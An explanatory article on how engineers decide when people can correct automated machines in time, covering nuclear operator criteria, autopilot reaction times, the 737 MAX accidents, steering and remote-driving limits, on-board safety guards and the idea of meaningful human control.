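The person inside an automated car may soon have no way to drive it. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A passenger who sees a pedestrian before the software detects them cannot steer away or press a brake pedal.

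## How do engineers decide which corrections to leave to a person?

Designers can leave a machine's error for a person to correct if that person has enough time. If not, they can limit the machine's force or speed so that errors develop more slowly. Where neither works, they have to automate the correction. Nuclear and aviation engineers have written rules for how much time a person must have before a design may rely on that person. Car regulators have put more effort into limiting the machine.

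### Minutes for a reactor crew

Some early American reactors depended on operators acting in time after a pipe broke. Emergency pumps first drew water from a tank to replace what was lost, and the operators then had to switch the pumps to recirculate the water that had leaked out. The time available depended on the size of the break. NRC's *Item B-17* records that in 1978 the regulator identified the need to set a time criterion for such actions and to decide when they had to be automatic.

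The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set time tests for deciding which safety actions designers can leave to operators. An action must pass these tests before a safety analysis can "take credit" for it, meaning count on it to keep the plant safe. If it fails, designers must automate the action or redesign the system. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a General Electric conference paper, describes the tests as simple rules with conservative margins for preliminary design. At that stage, there is usually no finished control room in which to time a crew.

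The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) calculates the time for diagnosis separately from the time for action. Suppose the rules allot 15 minutes to diagnosis and 5 to switching the pumps. The designer may rely on the crew if a small break leaves 30 minutes, but must automate the switch if a large one leaves 12, even if a good crew could manage it in 8. Some licensing analyses use the cruder assumption that operators do nothing for the first 30 minutes of a disturbance. This protects against slow diagnosis but can make a plant look less safe than it is.

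The current standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers validating and tracking response times. Tracking is needed because a later change to the plant can shorten the time available even if the operators' procedure stays the same. Under NRC guidance, manual actions during a fire should be shown to be reliable as well as feasible, so one successful demonstration isn't enough.

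### Seconds for a pilot

Aircraft designers have much less time to work with. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Section 25.1329* forbids an autopilot to cause hazardous loads or deviations from the flight path, even when it malfunctions. But the rule assumes that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time".

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) puts numbers on that period. One of the failures it covers is a "hardover", in which a control moves to its limit almost at once. Test pilots examine it in four steps:

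1. They introduce the failure at the most critical combination of weight, speed, altitude and other conditions.
2. They wait until a pilot flying on instruments could be expected to recognise the need to act. This normally takes at least one second, and movement of the control column alone does not count as a sign.
3. They wait for a further reaction time, which depends on the phase of flight.
4. They recover without any dangerous manoeuvre or excessive force on the controls.

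| Phase of flight | Reaction time after recognition (s) |
|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent and holding | 3 |
| Manoeuvring | 1 |
| Approach | 1 |
| Final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet | 0 |

In cruise, the pilot must still be able to recover the aircraft about four seconds after a hardover. Slower failures are harder to notice. The FAA warns that a gradual sideways drift in cruise may go unrecognised for a significant time unless an alarm detects the bank angle.

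The assumed reaction time affects how low an autopilot may fly. Suppose a failure on approach accelerates the aircraft downwards at 2 m/s², and the pilot recovers at half the acceleration of gravity, the most the FAA allows in this calculation. The aircraft sinks about 18 feet below its path if recovery starts after two seconds, and about 74 feet if it starts after four. On approaches without vertical guidance, an autopilot that lacks protection against such failures typically has to be off below 50 feet or twice the height loss, whichever is greater. The slower response would raise that limit from 50 to 148 feet.

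These reaction times date back to at least 1965, when the FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* used three seconds for climb, cruise and descent and one second for low approaches, on the grounds that at least one pilot had to monitor the autopilot at all times. The tests show whether an aircraft can still recover after the assumed delay, but they don't measure how long ordinary crews take to notice a failure, because the test pilot knows it is coming.

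### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on an assumption about pilots when it designed MCAS, an automatic function on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. A high reading from just one of the two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. Two cutout switches disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

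According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The NTSB's account gives no response time in seconds. The wording about immediate action matched FAA guidance, and Boeing used these assumptions on all its models. Based on them, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

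Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement. A faulty sensor, the failure behind both accidents, also sets off alarms, which the pilots in the simulator didn't have to deal with.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was reading about 20° higher than the right. The captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but after they retracted them again it acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation, but only partly in the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing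 all 189 people on board.

On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the first MCAS activation lasted nine seconds. The captain began to counter it about 12 seconds after it started. After a second activation, the crew apparently used the cutout switches. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the recorder showed electric trim working again. MCAS activated once more, and all 157 people on board died.

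On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same sensor fault. After several MCAS activations, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, used the cutout switches and completed the flight. The procedure could work, but only after someone had identified the problem among the other alarms. The accident crew repeatedly countered MCAS without disconnecting it, so a fast reaction alone wasn't enough. Assuming immediate action leaves no time for diagnosis, which nuclear engineers allow for separately.

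The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to:

- require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, and to change its design, procedures or training where needed
- require the same for every other large airliner certified in the US
- notify foreign regulators
- develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses
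- revise its rules to include those methods
- set design standards for systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action
- require airliners to have such systems.

The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not settle the causes of either 737 Max crash. But its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said of the certification process that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ..." (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019).

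The accidents also show a weakness in limiting each of an automatic system's actions separately. Each activation could move the stabiliser only so far, but the movements added up if the pilots didn't fully reverse them. A limit meant to keep an aircraft controllable has to cover the total movement.

### Limiting the machine's authority

An authority limit caps the force, speed or rate of change that an automatic system may command. The FAA lists both authority limits and crew intervention as ways to contain an autopilot failure. Cars need authority limits because a power-steering motor can be stronger than the driver.

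ISO 26262, the vehicle electronics standard, rates hazards partly by controllability. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, describes this as a driver's or passenger's ability to override the automation and avoid injury. Hazards in class C0 are controllable in general. At least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm in class C1, at least 90% in C2, and fewer than 90% in C3. Hazards that are harder to control need stricter safety measures in the electronics.

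Showing that a hazard belongs in an easier class requires testing many drivers. If 29 people in a trial all avoid a crash, engineers can be 95% confident that at least 90% of similar drivers would. Reaching the same confidence for at least 99% of drivers takes 299 people with no crashes. Even then, the result applies only to drivers as attentive as the participants.

UN Regulation 79 limits how strongly a car may steer itself. Australia's Department of Infrastructure's *ADR 90/01*, a draft rule that reproduces the regulation, contains three limits for lane-keeping systems in cars:

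- The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 N, about the weight of a 5 kg bag.
- The system may not be set to exceed a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s².
- Sideways jerk, the rate at which that acceleration changes, may not average more than 5 m/s³ over any half-second.

The system must also check that the driver is holding the wheel. It can let the driver go up to 15 seconds without hands on the wheel before displaying a warning, and it must add a sound after at most 30 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, it must switch itself off within another 30 seconds. UN rules for newer systems that combine steering and speed control likewise require the driver to monitor the road at all times.

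### A steering fault in numbers

Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is driving in the middle of a 3.6 m lane when a fault steers it to one side. It has 0.9 m to spare. At a constant sideways acceleration $a$, it covers a distance $d$ in

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a}},$$

which is 0.77 seconds for 3 m/s². With jerk capped at 5 m/s³, the acceleration takes 0.6 seconds to build up. The car moves only 18 cm in that time and needs about 1.05 seconds to cover the full 0.9 m.

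The driver has to act earlier than this, because the car is already moving sideways and keeps going until countersteering stops it. The last column assumes that the driver immediately produces 5 m/s² in the opposite direction:

| Limits on the faulty steering | Time to reach the edge of the lane (s) | Latest time to countersteer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s², no jerk limit | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 3 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 1.05 | 0.90 |
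| 1 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 1.95 | 1.86 |

By the usual estimates, drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 seconds to brake for a fully expected event and about 1.5 seconds for a surprise. If steering takes as long, a driver who is ready for the fault reacts in time only with the jerk limit, and a surprised driver is too late unless the acceleration stays near 0.5 m/s². The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is too long in every row. Drivers who are holding the wheel, whom the 50 N limit helps most, may do better than these figures suggest because they feel the wheel turn and their grip resists the movement.

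The regulation's jerk limit is also weaker than the table assumes. It applies to a half-second average, so the acceleration could jump instantly to 2.5 m/s² and rise to 3 m/s² half a second later. In that case, the car would reach the edge of the lane after 0.84 seconds. These limits contain a fault only if something other than the faulty software enforces them.

openpilot, driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai, follows the same approach. According to the company's page *Safety*, the driver must always be able to retake control immediately by braking or pressing a cancel button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. The page puts the steering limits at 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways movement of 1 m. This corresponds to a constant acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². To stay within that metre, a driver who countersteers at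 5 m/s² would have to begin after 0.74 seconds, again fast enough only for someone who is ready.

comma.ai acknowledges the need for attention. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* puts the driver's constant attention first among its three principles, and the software monitors the driver with a camera. But *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* objects that expecting people to react instantly to rare misbehaviour amounts to asking them to be "superhuman". The numbers support this objection for steering faults near the legal limit.

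### Speed limits for remote control

A speed limit for a remotely driven vehicle has to allow for the operator's reaction as well as the link. If the operator can see a clear distance $D$, reacts in $t_r$ seconds and brakes at $b$, the highest safe speed $v$ satisfies

$$v\,(t_r+\tau)+\frac{v^2}{2b}=D,$$

where $\tau$ is the round-trip delay. Take 20 m of clear road, a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s²:

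| Round-trip delay (ms) | Highest safe speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 31 |
| 300 | 29 |
| 500 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 24 |

Cutting the delay from 500 to 100 ms raises the safe speed by only 4 km/h, because the operator's reaction takes much longer than the link delay. A rule based on delay alone can allow far too much speed. The earlier example, which limits travel to 2 m per round trip, would permit 72 km/h at 100 ms, and the car would need 65 m to stop. Delay also makes steering unstable, which can require a lower speed than this table gives.

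*VALU3S's Transmission line latency*, a requirement from a research project, limits a remotely driven tow truck weighing 1,890 kg to 5 km/h, with one-way delays of up to 200 ms for video and 50 ms for commands. In one test, engineers raise the delays to 500 and 200 ms and check that the truck makes a safety stop. At 5 km/h, the truck moves 35 cm during the maximum permitted round-trip delay, and about 2.4 m if the operator also needs 1.5 seconds to react.

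UN Regulation 79 sets similar limits for parking a car by remote control from outside it. The car may travel at up to about 10 km/h and must stay within 6 m of the remote control. The driver has to keep a button pressed throughout, so letting go is a quick and simple override. The car must stop immediately if the driver releases the button or the signal fails. Surgeons who use motion scaling also give up some speed to make smaller errors.

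### When the machine is too weak

A car that steers gently enough for anyone to correct may be unable to follow the road. On a flat road at 100 km/h, a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² is enough for a bend with a radius of 257 m. The limit on this acceleration would have to fall to 0.24 m/s² to give drivers 2.72 seconds before the faulty car in the earlier example reaches the edge of its lane. The car could then follow only bends with a radius of more than 3 km.

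Even the limit of 3 m/s², which gives the driver time to correct a fault, can create an emergency when a bend tightens unexpectedly. If the radius falls to 200 m, a car at 100 km/h needs 3.9 m/s² to stay in its lane. With the steering held at 3 m/s², the car drifts 0.9 m outwards in about 1.4 seconds unless the driver helps.

Regulators have debated this problem. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) lists a British proposal to let lane-keeping systems exceed the limit on tightening curves. A later proposal in the GlobalAutoRegs archive would have let them exceed it by 40%, to 4.2 m/s², for up to two seconds. The Dutch expert opposed it, and it is now listed as "withdrawn". The Australian draft has a narrower allowance. A system may exceed its manufacturer's declared maximum by 40% for two seconds, but the car's total may not go above 3.3 m/s². In the example, the car would then drift to the edge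 of the lane in 1.8 seconds instead of 1.4.

Avoiding an obstacle can require even more force. To move 2 m sideways and straighten out, a car limited to 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration needs at least 1.6 seconds, or 45 m at 100 km/h. At 6 m/s², it needs 1.2 seconds and 32 m. Only the stronger system could therefore avoid an obstacle 40 m ahead, but a driver would also find it harder to correct if it swerved by mistake. Uber faced the same choice with braking, and the low limits it set made the Tempe crash worse.

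Regulation 79 has separate rules for emergency steering. The system may intervene only when it detects a risk of collision, and it may not steer the car off the road or into another road user. It generally has to stay within the lane markings, and where a marking is missing, it may move the car no more than 0.75 m to that side. These rules limit where the car may go but let the system steer hard within that space. The driver can still override the system with 50 N of force on the steering wheel, but a swerve lasting about a second will usually be over before the driver can tell whether it was a mistake.

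## What protects people when nobody can intervene in time?

If a harmful movement would be over before a person could judge it, something on the machine has to stop it. An on-board guard checks each command just before the machine carries it out, and replaces unsafe commands without waiting for anyone. It can be much simpler than the controller it checks, because it only has to recognise when the machine is about to lose its last safe option and then take that option, not control the machine well.

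### Switching to a simpler controller

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and co-workers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for machines whose main controller is too complicated to prove safe. It adds a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and a monitor that chooses between the two many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
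2. The monitor works out the worst state the machine could reach before the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. The complex controller regains control only once the machine is well inside the region from which recovery is possible.

Engineers call the wider family of such methods runtime assurance, because safety depends on a check during operation instead of a proof about the complex controller. Engineers still have to know exactly where the recoverable region ends, and the monitor has to switch controllers before the machine leaves it.

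Take the machine described earlier that diverges at 3 per second, and suppose its motor can correct by at most 30 cm/s. At 10 cm from its target, the machine drifts outwards at 30 cm/s, so beyond that point no controller can bring it back. The monitor can't wait until then, because a faulty controller may push outwards at full strength until the switch takes effect. If the switch takes $\Delta$ seconds, the monitor has to start it before the error reaches

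$$x_{\text{switch}}=10\left(2e^{-3\Delta}-1\right)\ \text{cm}.$$

| Time for the switch to take effect (ms) | Largest error at which to switch (cm) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 200 | 1.0 |

If the delay exceeds about 230 ms, the limit falls below zero and the monitor could never let the complex controller run. The monitor has to be on the machine itself, because a slow network link alone could use up the 230 ms.

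### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex replaces the whole controller even if a slightly weaker command would have been safe. A control barrier function allows a smaller intervention. The designer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter then accepts any command that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The machine may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. If a command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the nearest one that obeys it.

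For a robot heading towards a wall, $h$ can be the distance $d$ to the wall, and the rule limits the speed to $\alpha d$. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, a robot 2 m away may travel at 2 m/s, and at 1 m it must slow to 1 m/s. If the measurement has no delay, the robot never touches the wall. But if the measurement is half a second old, a robot that starts 2 m away and always moves at the permitted speed hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s.

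The remedy is to apply the rule to a predicted distance $\hat d$ and subtract the largest error $\delta$ that the prediction might contain:

$$v\le\alpha(\hat d-\delta).$$

If the predictor puts the robot 1 m from the wall when the command takes effect, and may be wrong by up to 30 cm, the limit is 0.7 m/s. The error-growth bound given earlier can supply $\delta$. Because $\delta$ increases with the delay, a cautious filter slows the robot down more when the link is slower.

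In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this problem for machines whose commands are also limited, for example by a car's maximum braking. They simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s, 105 m behind another car travelling at a constant 14 m/s. The controller's target speed was 24 m/s, and the safety filter had to keep a safe gap, 48 m at the initial speeds, without braking harder than about 2 m/s². Commands took 1.2 seconds to take effect.

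| Filter | Safe gap | Braking limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the delay | broken | broken |
| Predicts with the correct delay | kept | kept |
| Predicts with half the true delay, no margin | broken | – |
| Predicts with half the true delay, with margin | kept | kept |

*The dash marks a result that the paper does not single out.*

The filter's safety margin is small far from danger and grows near the edge of the safe region, so it interferes little with ordinary driving. It guarantees safety only if it is large enough to cover the effect of prediction errors. Larger errors can carry the car past the edge, though only by a limited distance. The guarantee also excludes commands already sent when the filter starts, because they can't be recalled. With a wider margin, keeping the required gap may take harder braking than the limit allows. No permitted command would then exist, so the designer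 has to check that the gap requirement and the braking limit never conflict.

The simulation is an easy test in one respect, because the car ahead never brakes. A designer can put bounds on an error in the delay much more easily than on another driver's decisions.

*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) describes a guard program for remote driving. The program plans several steps ahead and looks for steering and speed commands that stay close to the operator's while avoiding obstacles. It can override the operator's commands, but a limit on how far it may turn the wheels from the operator's setting keeps it from surprising the operator. Both this limit and the rule against collisions are soft, which means the program can break either one at a large penalty in its calculations. It therefore always produces a command, even when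 none satisfies both, but that command isn't guaranteed to be safe. The display shows the operator how far the guard could steer the car to either side. Saparia and colleagues tested the design in a car simulator with a program in place of the operator, so the tests can't show whether people would accept the corrections.

A guard's usefulness also depends on whether it makes the right kind of movement. In their August 2026 simulations of a robot arm dodging a ball, Hu and colleagues also compared their guard with three others. The ball started about 1.5 m from the end of the arm and could cover that distance in 0.43 seconds, too fast for a remote operator. All four guards faced the same launches:

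| Guard | Collisions, current obstacle data | Collisions, data 150 ms late |
|---|---|---|
| Slows the arm near an obstacle | 28.2% | 28.3% |
| Control barrier function | 23.8% | 28.1% |
| Pushes the arm away from the obstacle | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Turns the arm's path aside, with prediction | 17.3% | 19.9% |

Slowing the arm did worst with current data, and delay hardly affected its result, presumably because a stationary arm is still in the ball's way. The control barrier function did not keep the arm safe either. Hu and colleagues let it break its own rule when no command satisfied that rule, as Saparia and colleagues do, and it worked from noisy positions. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that a safe command exists, which isn't always true when a fast ball is half a second away. All four guards protected only the end of the arm, and scripted movements replaced the operator. Hu and colleagues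 also tried their guard on a real arm while a person stacked paper cups. The arm avoided both a fixed obstacle and a moving one, but they report no failure rate for these trials.

### The free corridor

A remotely driven car may lose its link at any moment, so it needs somewhere to stop without help. The free corridor is the area the car would sweep if it braked now. Tang Chen (2015), in *Methods for Improving the Control of Teleoperated Vehicles*, built a version that works like this:

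1. The car reports its speed and how fast it is turning.
2. A computer calculates the path the car would follow under emergency braking, and where it would stop.
3. The operator's display draws this area over the video.
4. The operator drives so that the area always stays free of obstacles.
5. If the link fails, the car brakes and steers itself along the last calculated path.

On a straight road, the length of the corridor is

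$$L=v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2b},$$

where $t_d$ is the delay before braking begins and $b$ is the deceleration. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², the corridor is about 11 m long at 30 km/h and 28 m at 50 km/h. The last column shows where the car would really stop if a slippery road allowed only half that deceleration:

| Speed (km/h) | Travel before braking (m) | Braking distance (m) | Corridor (m) | Stop on a slippery road (m) |
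|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 11.2 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 4.2 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 52.4 |

On a slippery road, a car can stop far beyond the end of a corridor calculated for a dry one, and an operator can hardly judge from video how slippery the road is. Tang Chen's simulations suggest staying below 40 km/h and cornering gently in the wet. The calculation can also overestimate the brakes. The test car, an Audi Q7 with added actuators, decelerated at an average of about 5 m/s² in one measured stop, roughly half of what the dry-road formula assumed, so Tang Chen added a correction factor.

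The car also has to stay inside the corridor as it brakes. On a steady curve at 30 km/h, a controller that simply steered according to the predicted path stayed within 25 cm of it. A more elaborate controller that used an estimate of the car's position to correct the steering went about 1.5 m off course in a straight-line stop because the estimate was inaccurate. But in curves that were still tightening when the link failed, a different controller with feedback generally followed the path better than controllers without it. That controller strayed too far when the steering was changing quickly, while the more elaborate one stayed acceptably close.

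The corridor protects only against stationary obstacles. In the example above, a car needs almost four seconds to stop from 50 km/h, and in that time a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers nearly 6 m. Before the link fails, the operator must also keep the corridor clear of people who might walk into it.

A system that watches for moving obstacles can protect people in some cases when the operator cannot react in time. Hosseini (2018), in *Conception of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems for Precise and Safe Control*, proposes one that predicts the paths of road users around the car and automatically slows the car if one of them is about to cross its path. For hazards to the side, the system instead applies a force to the operator's steering wheel. The speed reduction can work without the operator, but the steering force helps only if the operator responds and the link carries that response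 to the car.

### When the data stop arriving

After a link fails, a machine can keep executing its last command without current information. A timeout ends this by triggering a response when no new data arrive. Tang Chen's car was due to receive a command every 40 ms and treated the link as lost after five consecutive commands were missing, which took 200 ms. At 50 km/h, this delay adds 2.8 m to the stopping distance, which the corridor has to include.

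The right timeout depends on how much the link's delay normally varies. Hosseini reports a drive over a commercial 4G network on which the combined delay for images and commands averaged 138 ms but reached 445 ms. In the haircutting session between Mexico and Finland, the robot's newest data were at one point 543 ms old. A 200 ms limit would have interrupted that session, but a 600 ms limit would not have. With the longer limit, a car at 50 km/h would travel another 5.6 m before braking. Designers can use both limits, making the car slow down at the shorter one and stop only at the longer one.

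A machine has to check how old each message is, as well as whether messages are arriving. If a clogged network delivers commands regularly but a full second late, a timer that restarts with each message never runs out. A car can detect the delay using time stamps and synchronised clocks, or it can number its own messages and have the operator's computer return the numbers, which gives the round-trip delay from the car's clock alone. A guard also has to check the age of its sensor data, because a frozen camera image can show an empty road indefinitely.

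### Santa Monica: the car acts first

When an automated car can't continue safely, it is supposed to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. At SAE level 4, the level Waymo claims for its cars, the system has to do this without a driver. The same on-board equipment also has to brake for sudden hazards when nothing has failed.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of such a case. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was passing a queue of vehicles at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and ran into the road between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries. The remote assistant,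 in Michigan, called emergency services only after the collision.

Waymo said its robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before it hit a girl, which reduced the energy of the impact to about an eighth (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026). If the car braked at 8 m/s², it began about 3 m before the point of impact, a distance it would have covered in 0.4 seconds at 17 mph. A remote driver who saw the girl at the same moment would have needed at least 0.5 seconds to brake, given Waymo's 300 ms round trip and the fastest human reaction of 200 ms, so the car would have hit her before it slowed at all.

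Waymo also claims that, by its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison assumes the human would have been driving at the same speed as the car, and speed is what matters most here. Braking that slows a car from 17 to 6 mph would stop a car travelling at 15.9 mph in the same distance, whatever the deceleration. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. If the car had still been travelling at 15 mph when it began to brake at the same point, it would have stopped just short of her.

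A safety system that brakes at the last moment can't make up for a controller that approaches a hidden danger too fast. NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry five days after the collision and noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. EVMagz (2026) reports that the regulator is asking whether the car was cautious enough in those surroundings.

### The Cruise crash: the wrong kind of stop

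A minimal risk manoeuvre can injure someone if the car's software misclassifies what has happened. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and was programmed to respond by pulling over to the kerb. The car dragged the woman underneath it for about 6 m, reaching roughly 7 mph (11 km/h). She was seriously injured.

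Pulling over is a sensible default because a car stopped in a traffic lane endangers others. But this car had already stopped, and it needed much more information to move safely than to stay where it was. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar collision.

In Santa Monica, the car stopped by itself and moved to the kerb only after the remote assistant had given it directions. This division of work makes sense because only the braking was too urgent to wait for a person. It still depends on what the assistant can see, since someone who looks only at the forward camera could also miss a person under the car.

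### A guard that a pilot can override

An automatic guard can take control of a fighter aircraft without permanently removing the pilot's authority. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014 and later on the F-35. It continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, and the pilot can override it throughout.

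The system is designed to act late because fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If it intervened early, it would get in their way, and they might switch it off. The designers put avoiding harm first and not impeding the pilot second, both ahead of preventing collisions.

A warning would have to come much earlier than an automatic pull-up. Suppose an F-16 dives at 250 m/s at an angle of 30°. A pull-up at five times the force of gravity uses about 210 m of height. A pilot who needs two seconds to react to a warning loses another 250 m first, so the warning has to sound at about 460 m, where many intentional dives would also set it off. An automatic system doesn't need to allow for the pilot's reaction time, so it can wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose.

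In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The instructor, flying another aircraft, repeatedly told the student by radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive while the student was still unconscious. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. This is strong evidence that it works, because an aircraft in such a dive would almost certainly have crashed. But the count doesn't include unnecessary activations, and the system doesn't protect against collisions with other aircraft or with obstacles missing from its map.

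Auto GCAS can also pull up safely on a false alarm because the sky above a diving aircraft is nearly always empty. Road vehicles lack this advantage because they have other road users around them when they brake or swerve.

### When the guard itself is the danger

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate guard may mostly react to hazards that don't exist. If a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 km and its guard falsely detects a hazard every 10,000 km, ten out of eleven emergency stops will be unnecessary. Uber's system suppressed braking for a second in Tempe to avoid such stops.

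An automatic braking guard can wait until the driver could no longer steer around the obstacle, because braking earlier might contradict what the driver intends. Tang Chen describes this rule and gives figures for a two-metre-wide car approaching an obstacle of the same width, with 8 m/s² available for both braking and swerving. Below about 41 km/h, swerving takes more distance than braking, so the guard can still stop the car in time if it waits until the last chance to swerve. At 60 km/h, the last chance to swerve comes 12 m before the obstacle, but stopping takes 17 m. If the guard waits that long, the car hits the obstacle at about 34 km/h. At higher speeds, waiting therefore avoids some false alarms, but it also means that the guard only slows the car before some collisions it could have prevented.

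A guard can also fail because its sensors give it false data. On Qantas flight 72, the functions meant to prevent a stall acted on the same false data that misled other systems, and on the 737 MAX a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS. Suppose the controller and the guard each fail in one out of 1,000 dangerous situations. If their failures are independent, both fail in one situation out of a million. If a tenth of the controller's failures come from a sensor that the guard also uses, both fail in about one out of 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

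Designers can reduce this risk by giving the guard its own sensor, preferably of a different type. Independence matters for computers and brakes as well. A safety review of Tang Chen's test car rated failure of the on-board computer one of the two most serious hazards, because that computer also had to carry out the emergency stop. The proposed remedy was a separate component that monitors the computer and can start braking by itself.

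The other hazard with the highest rating was a vehicle following too closely. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, one second apart, and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². If the guard brakes the front car at 4 m/s², the car behind stops with about 5 m to spare. If the guard brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it. Tang Chen suggests gentler braking when someone is close behind and the road ahead allows it. This requires a longer corridor, 28 m instead of 16 m in this example, so the operator has to either drive more slowly or keep more road clear.

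In some places, even a gentle stop is dangerous. A car that loses its link on a railway crossing shouldn't stay there, and one that stops in a motorway lane at night may cause a worse crash than the fault would have. A car can carry enough automation to reach the next safe place at low speed, but this means relying on the equipment for longer after something has already failed. At a railway crossing, a remote operator can avoid the need for this by entering only when the whole free corridor, including the length of the car, fits beyond the tracks. Until then, the car waits in front of the crossing, where it can remain safely if the link fails.

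## What does meaningful human override require in law and in practice?

A legal duty of human oversight can mean that someone decided beforehand what a machine may do, understood how it might fail and is accountable for the result. Philosophers developed this meaning in the debate about autonomous weapons. The duty can't mean that someone corrects each error as it happens if the errors are over within a second.

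### Control without a last-second decision

"Meaningful human control" began as a political demand about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Some critics insist that a person must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) rejects this requirement and proposes two conditions that a person can satisfy well before the machine acts.

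They call the first condition tracking. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on, including in new situations. One of their examples is a program that correctly separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, but only by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A good record therefore doesn't prove that a system meets the condition. The Tempe software failed it because the software allowed for pedestrians only at crosswalks, and a driver has the same reason to brake for a pedestrian elsewhere on the road.

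The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

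Drunk drivers may be unable to avoid a crash, but they are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to the collision avoidance systems in airliners. Pilots can override such a system, but they normally defer to it in a split-second emergency. Their main duty is to check the system beforehand or have someone else check it. If a pilot could not have discovered a flaw, the responsibility may lie with the people who designed or maintained the equipment.

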